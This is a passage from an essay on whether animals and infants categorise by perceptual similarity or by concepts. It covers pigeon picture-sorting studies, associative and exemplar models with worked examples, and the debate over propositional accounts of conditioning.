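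The pigeons' mistakes with tissue are also what we would expect if the birds responded to likeness. The benign picture they found hardest had densely packed cells that looked rather like a sheet of cancer cells, and one of the difficult cancer pictures had few cells and contained structures that resembled normal ducts. However, the researchers looked for these resemblances only after they knew which pictures the birds had found difficult.

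People can use what they know when looks are a poor guide. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* (Vonk, 2013) describes an experiment in which people, squirrel monkeys and pigeons had to pick out kingfishers from other birds, birds from other animals, and animals from things that were not animals. People found all three tasks easy, but the monkeys and pigeons had trouble separating birds from other animals. Kingfishers look much alike, whereas an ostrich and a wren do not. But looks can't explain everything, because animals look even less alike than birds do, and separating animals from other things was not the hardest task.

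### A simple rule for learning from food

Edward Wasserman, who worked on the tissue experiment, thinks that pigeons sort pictures by forming associations. In a common kind of associative model, each feature of a picture has a link to each response, and the links present on a trial add up to an expectation of food. After the trial, the model changes these links in proportion to its error:

change in expectation = learning rate × (food received − food expected).

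Suppose food counts as 1, no food counts as 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. If a pigeon starts with no expectation and gets food every time, its expectation rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, approaching 1. A feature that occurs mostly in pictures of people becomes strongly linked to pecking. A patch of sky occurs as often without people as with them, so it ends up with little influence. The model doesn't need a rule about people or a representation of people in general.

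In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) studied pigeons on sorting tasks that seem to require advanced thought and attention. They concluded from computer modelling that pigeons don't use such processes and that a simple associative mechanism may be enough. In *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue used patterns of sectioned rings designed to make a sorting rule very hard to find. Wasserman told the University of Iowa that pigeons lack the "high-level thinking process" that people use, and that this helps them learn in some ways.

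A model that fits the pigeons' choices shows that they could be learning in this simple way, but a more complicated process might produce the same choices. The reasons to prefer the simple model are that it needs fewer assumptions and that it succeeds on tasks that seemed too hard for it.

Pigeons can also link things that look nothing alike. A chapter of *Avian Visual Cognition* explains that if several kinds of object lead to the same result, pigeons come to treat them as equivalent. So, like the babies who saw a second mobile move, they don't rely on appearance alone.

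### Adding up likenesses

*Exemplar models* offer a more exact account of how likeness to past cases can decide a new one. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an early version in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky developed it in the 1980s. On these models, a learner stores the individual examples it has met, together with the response that was right for each. When something new appears, the learner does the following:

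1. It measures the distance d between the new thing and each stored example, in a space like Gauker's perceptual similarity space.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, exp(−d). This is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly towards 0 as the distance grows.
3. It adds up the similarities to the examples in each group.
4. It chooses group A with a probability equal to A's total divided by the total for both groups.

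Suppose that a pigeon has stored two pictures in group A and two in group B. A new picture is at distances 0.5 and 2 from the pictures in A, and at a distance of 1 from each picture in B. The totals are:

* A: exp(−0.5) + exp(−2) = 0.607 + 0.135 = 0.742
* B: exp(−1) + exp(−1) = 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736

The new picture is further on average from group A (1.25) than from group B (1), so a learner that went by average distance would choose B. But the exemplar model chooses A slightly more than half the time, because the new picture's closeness to one picture in A makes up for its distance from the other.

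How much a close look-alike counts depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. If the learner notices fine differences, so that every distance doubles, the totals become 0.386 for A and 0.271 for B, and the model chooses A 59 per cent of the time. If every distance is halved, B's total is slightly higher. The learner can also weight some dimensions more than others, which is how Coudray explained which respects of likeness matter.

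The model explains the pigeons' results with X-rays. A bird can classify an old image correctly even if the other images don't help, because the old image perfectly matches its own stored copy. A new image has no stored copy, so if benign lumps look no more like one another than like malignant ones, the two totals will be about equal and the bird will have to guess. With the slices of tissue, pictures of the same kind presumably looked more alike, so the birds could sort new ones.

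But one of Rovee-Collier's results is hard to reconcile with the model. In the 1993 experiments, some babies trained with one mobile on the first day and another on the second. On the third day they kicked vigorously at a mobile they had never seen, but not at the one from the first day. If babies respond to summed similarity, they should have kicked more at the first day's mobile. The three mobiles took turns in each role, so we can give any two of them the same average similarity, s. The first mobile then has a total of 1 + s, because it matches itself perfectly, while the new one has a smaller total, 2s. Each group had only six babies, but three earlier studies had also found that babies failed to respond to the first day's mobile. Perhaps a baby that has seen the mobile change learns to expect a change. Whatever the explanation, the babies' kicking depended on more than the amount of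 similarity.

### Old cases that get in the way of a rule

In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested whether adults who know an explicit rule still rely on old examples. They used drawings of imaginary animals that were either "builders" or "diggers", and told some people a rule that settled every case. For example, an animal was a builder if it had at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots. People practised on a few animals and then sorted new ones, some of which closely resembled a practice animal from the same group and others one from the opposite group.

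The rule worked equally well for both. Yet people were slower and made more mistakes when the new animal looked like an old one from the wrong group. They knew the rule and were trying to follow it, but the earlier animal still influenced their answers.

Counting two features out of three takes some effort, so people might have used their memories as a shortcut. Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues addressed this possibility in four experiments published in 2010. They gave people simple rules that were always right and varied likeness only in features that were not part of the rules, so paying attention to likeness could only make people do worse. Likeness still affected both their mistakes and how long they took to answer. After comparing the experiments, the researchers concluded that people can't choose to stop likeness from influencing them.

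This resembles the finding that people told to recall proverbs with a similar structure could not bring better ones to mind. Hahn's finding is stronger in one way, because nobody asked the participants to remember anything.

The experiments show that likeness has effects of its own even when adults have the right concepts and a rule for applying them. Since this influence persists when it is useless and people have something better to go on, it probably doesn't depend on their judging that the likeness is relevant. But the experiments don't show that likeness works without concepts in adults. Someone who learned that a certain animal was a builder may have stored it *as* a builder, and the resemblance would then bring back a concept along with the picture.

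### Whether sorting new cases is already having a concept

A conceptualist may reply that the pigeons do have concepts. They respond one way to new pictures of people and another way to other pictures, and on the most lenient standard that is enough to have the concept *person*. Psychologists often speak of "natural concepts" in pigeons for this reason. Another chapter of *Avian Visual Cognition* recommends the term "category learning" instead, and keeps "abstract concept" for a rule that applies beyond the things used to teach it.

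We can say that a pigeon has a concept of a person if it sorts new photographs correctly, but the wording matters less than the order of explanation. If the exemplar model is right, the pigeon has this concept because new photographs resemble the old ones that brought food. It does not apply the concept first and then respond. The concept would name what the bird can do, and could not also explain how it does it. Heck made a similar point against Byrne, insisting that a concept should partly explain why someone can have certain beliefs.

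A stricter standard would require the pigeon to reuse its concept in reasoning. The exemplar model contains nothing the pigeon could reuse in this way, because it has only stored pictures and the responses that go with them, and no part of it stands for people in general. In the associative model, however, links can carry what a pigeon learns about one kind of object over to others that lead to the same result, which gives the bird some of the benefits of having a concept. But extending a response to other members of a group is much less than being able to think that one person is taller than another, or that there is nobody here.

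Some psychologists think a human concept is a set of stored examples. If so, the pigeon's stored examples are the same kind of thing as a person's concept of a bird. But it is hard to explain how sets of examples could combine in thought. A person can understand "striped apple" without ever having seen one. An exemplar theory of concepts therefore has to add something to the process that sorts the pictures, and the pigeon may lack that addition.

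### Whether conditioning is really reasoning

In 2009, Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond raised a more radical objection in *The Propositional Nature of Human Associative Learning*. They deny that people have any mechanism that automatically forms links between events. In their view, a person who starts to sweat at a tone that has come before electric shocks has come to believe, through conscious, effortful reasoning, that the tone signals a shock. If they are right, even the simplest human conditioning requires propositions, and therefore concepts.

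People in conditioning experiments usually show a learned response only if they have noticed how the events are related. Telling people that a shock will follow a tone can be enough to make them react to the tone, and telling them that the shocks are over can remove the reaction.

They also appeal to *blocking*. Suppose someone learns that a certain food gives a patient an allergic reaction, and then that eating it with a second food gives the same reaction. People tend to conclude that the second food is harmless. The error rule given earlier explains this easily, because the first food already predicts the reaction and so leaves no error from which to learn about the second. But people might instead reason that two harmful foods would have produced a worse reaction. In support of this, blocking is stronger in people who have first learned that two causes together have a larger effect, and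 weaker in people who are doing another demanding task at the same time. Neither finding would be expected if people were only forming a simple link between food and reaction.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Pierre Perruchet's 1985 experiment. People heard a tone that was followed, at random, by a puff of air to the eye half the time. After several tones in a row with a puff, they thought the next tone was less likely to bring one, as in the gambler's fallacy, but they were more likely to blink at it. Their blinking followed what had just happened, as an associative model predicts, and went against their beliefs. Critics suggest that a run of puffs may make the eye more sensitive, in which case the blinks would not show learning about the tone.

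Mitchell and colleagues' argument is about people who can follow instructions and say what they expect, and it is much harder to make for infants. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes an experiment in which young children learned two actions, each with its own effect. The experimenters then made one of the effects less attractive. Children over 27 months chose the action that led to the effect they still liked. Younger children, from 16 months, had also learned both actions and come to prefer one effect, but their choices didn't reflect that preference. If they believed that one action would produce the effect they preferred, it is hard to see why they didn't choose that action. A three-month-old's kick is even less likely to depend on such a belief.

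Some evidence suggests that other animals reason. In 2006 Tom Beckers and colleagues found that blocking in rats, too, depends on whether the rats have experienced effects that add together. Mark Haselgrove replied in 2010 that associative models can explain this result if the earlier training changes how rats generalise from one event to another, in which case likeness would again be responsible.

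Even for adults, the propositional theory has to allow for something besides reasoning. A person wondering whether a new food is safe first has to remember a relevant meal. Mitchell and colleagues accept that perception and memory supply such material automatically, and deny only that a separate mechanism forms links. But if what comes to mind depends on likeness, likeness can affect the conclusion before any reasoning starts. In Hahn's experiments, likeness affected people's answers even though the rule was all they needed to work them out.
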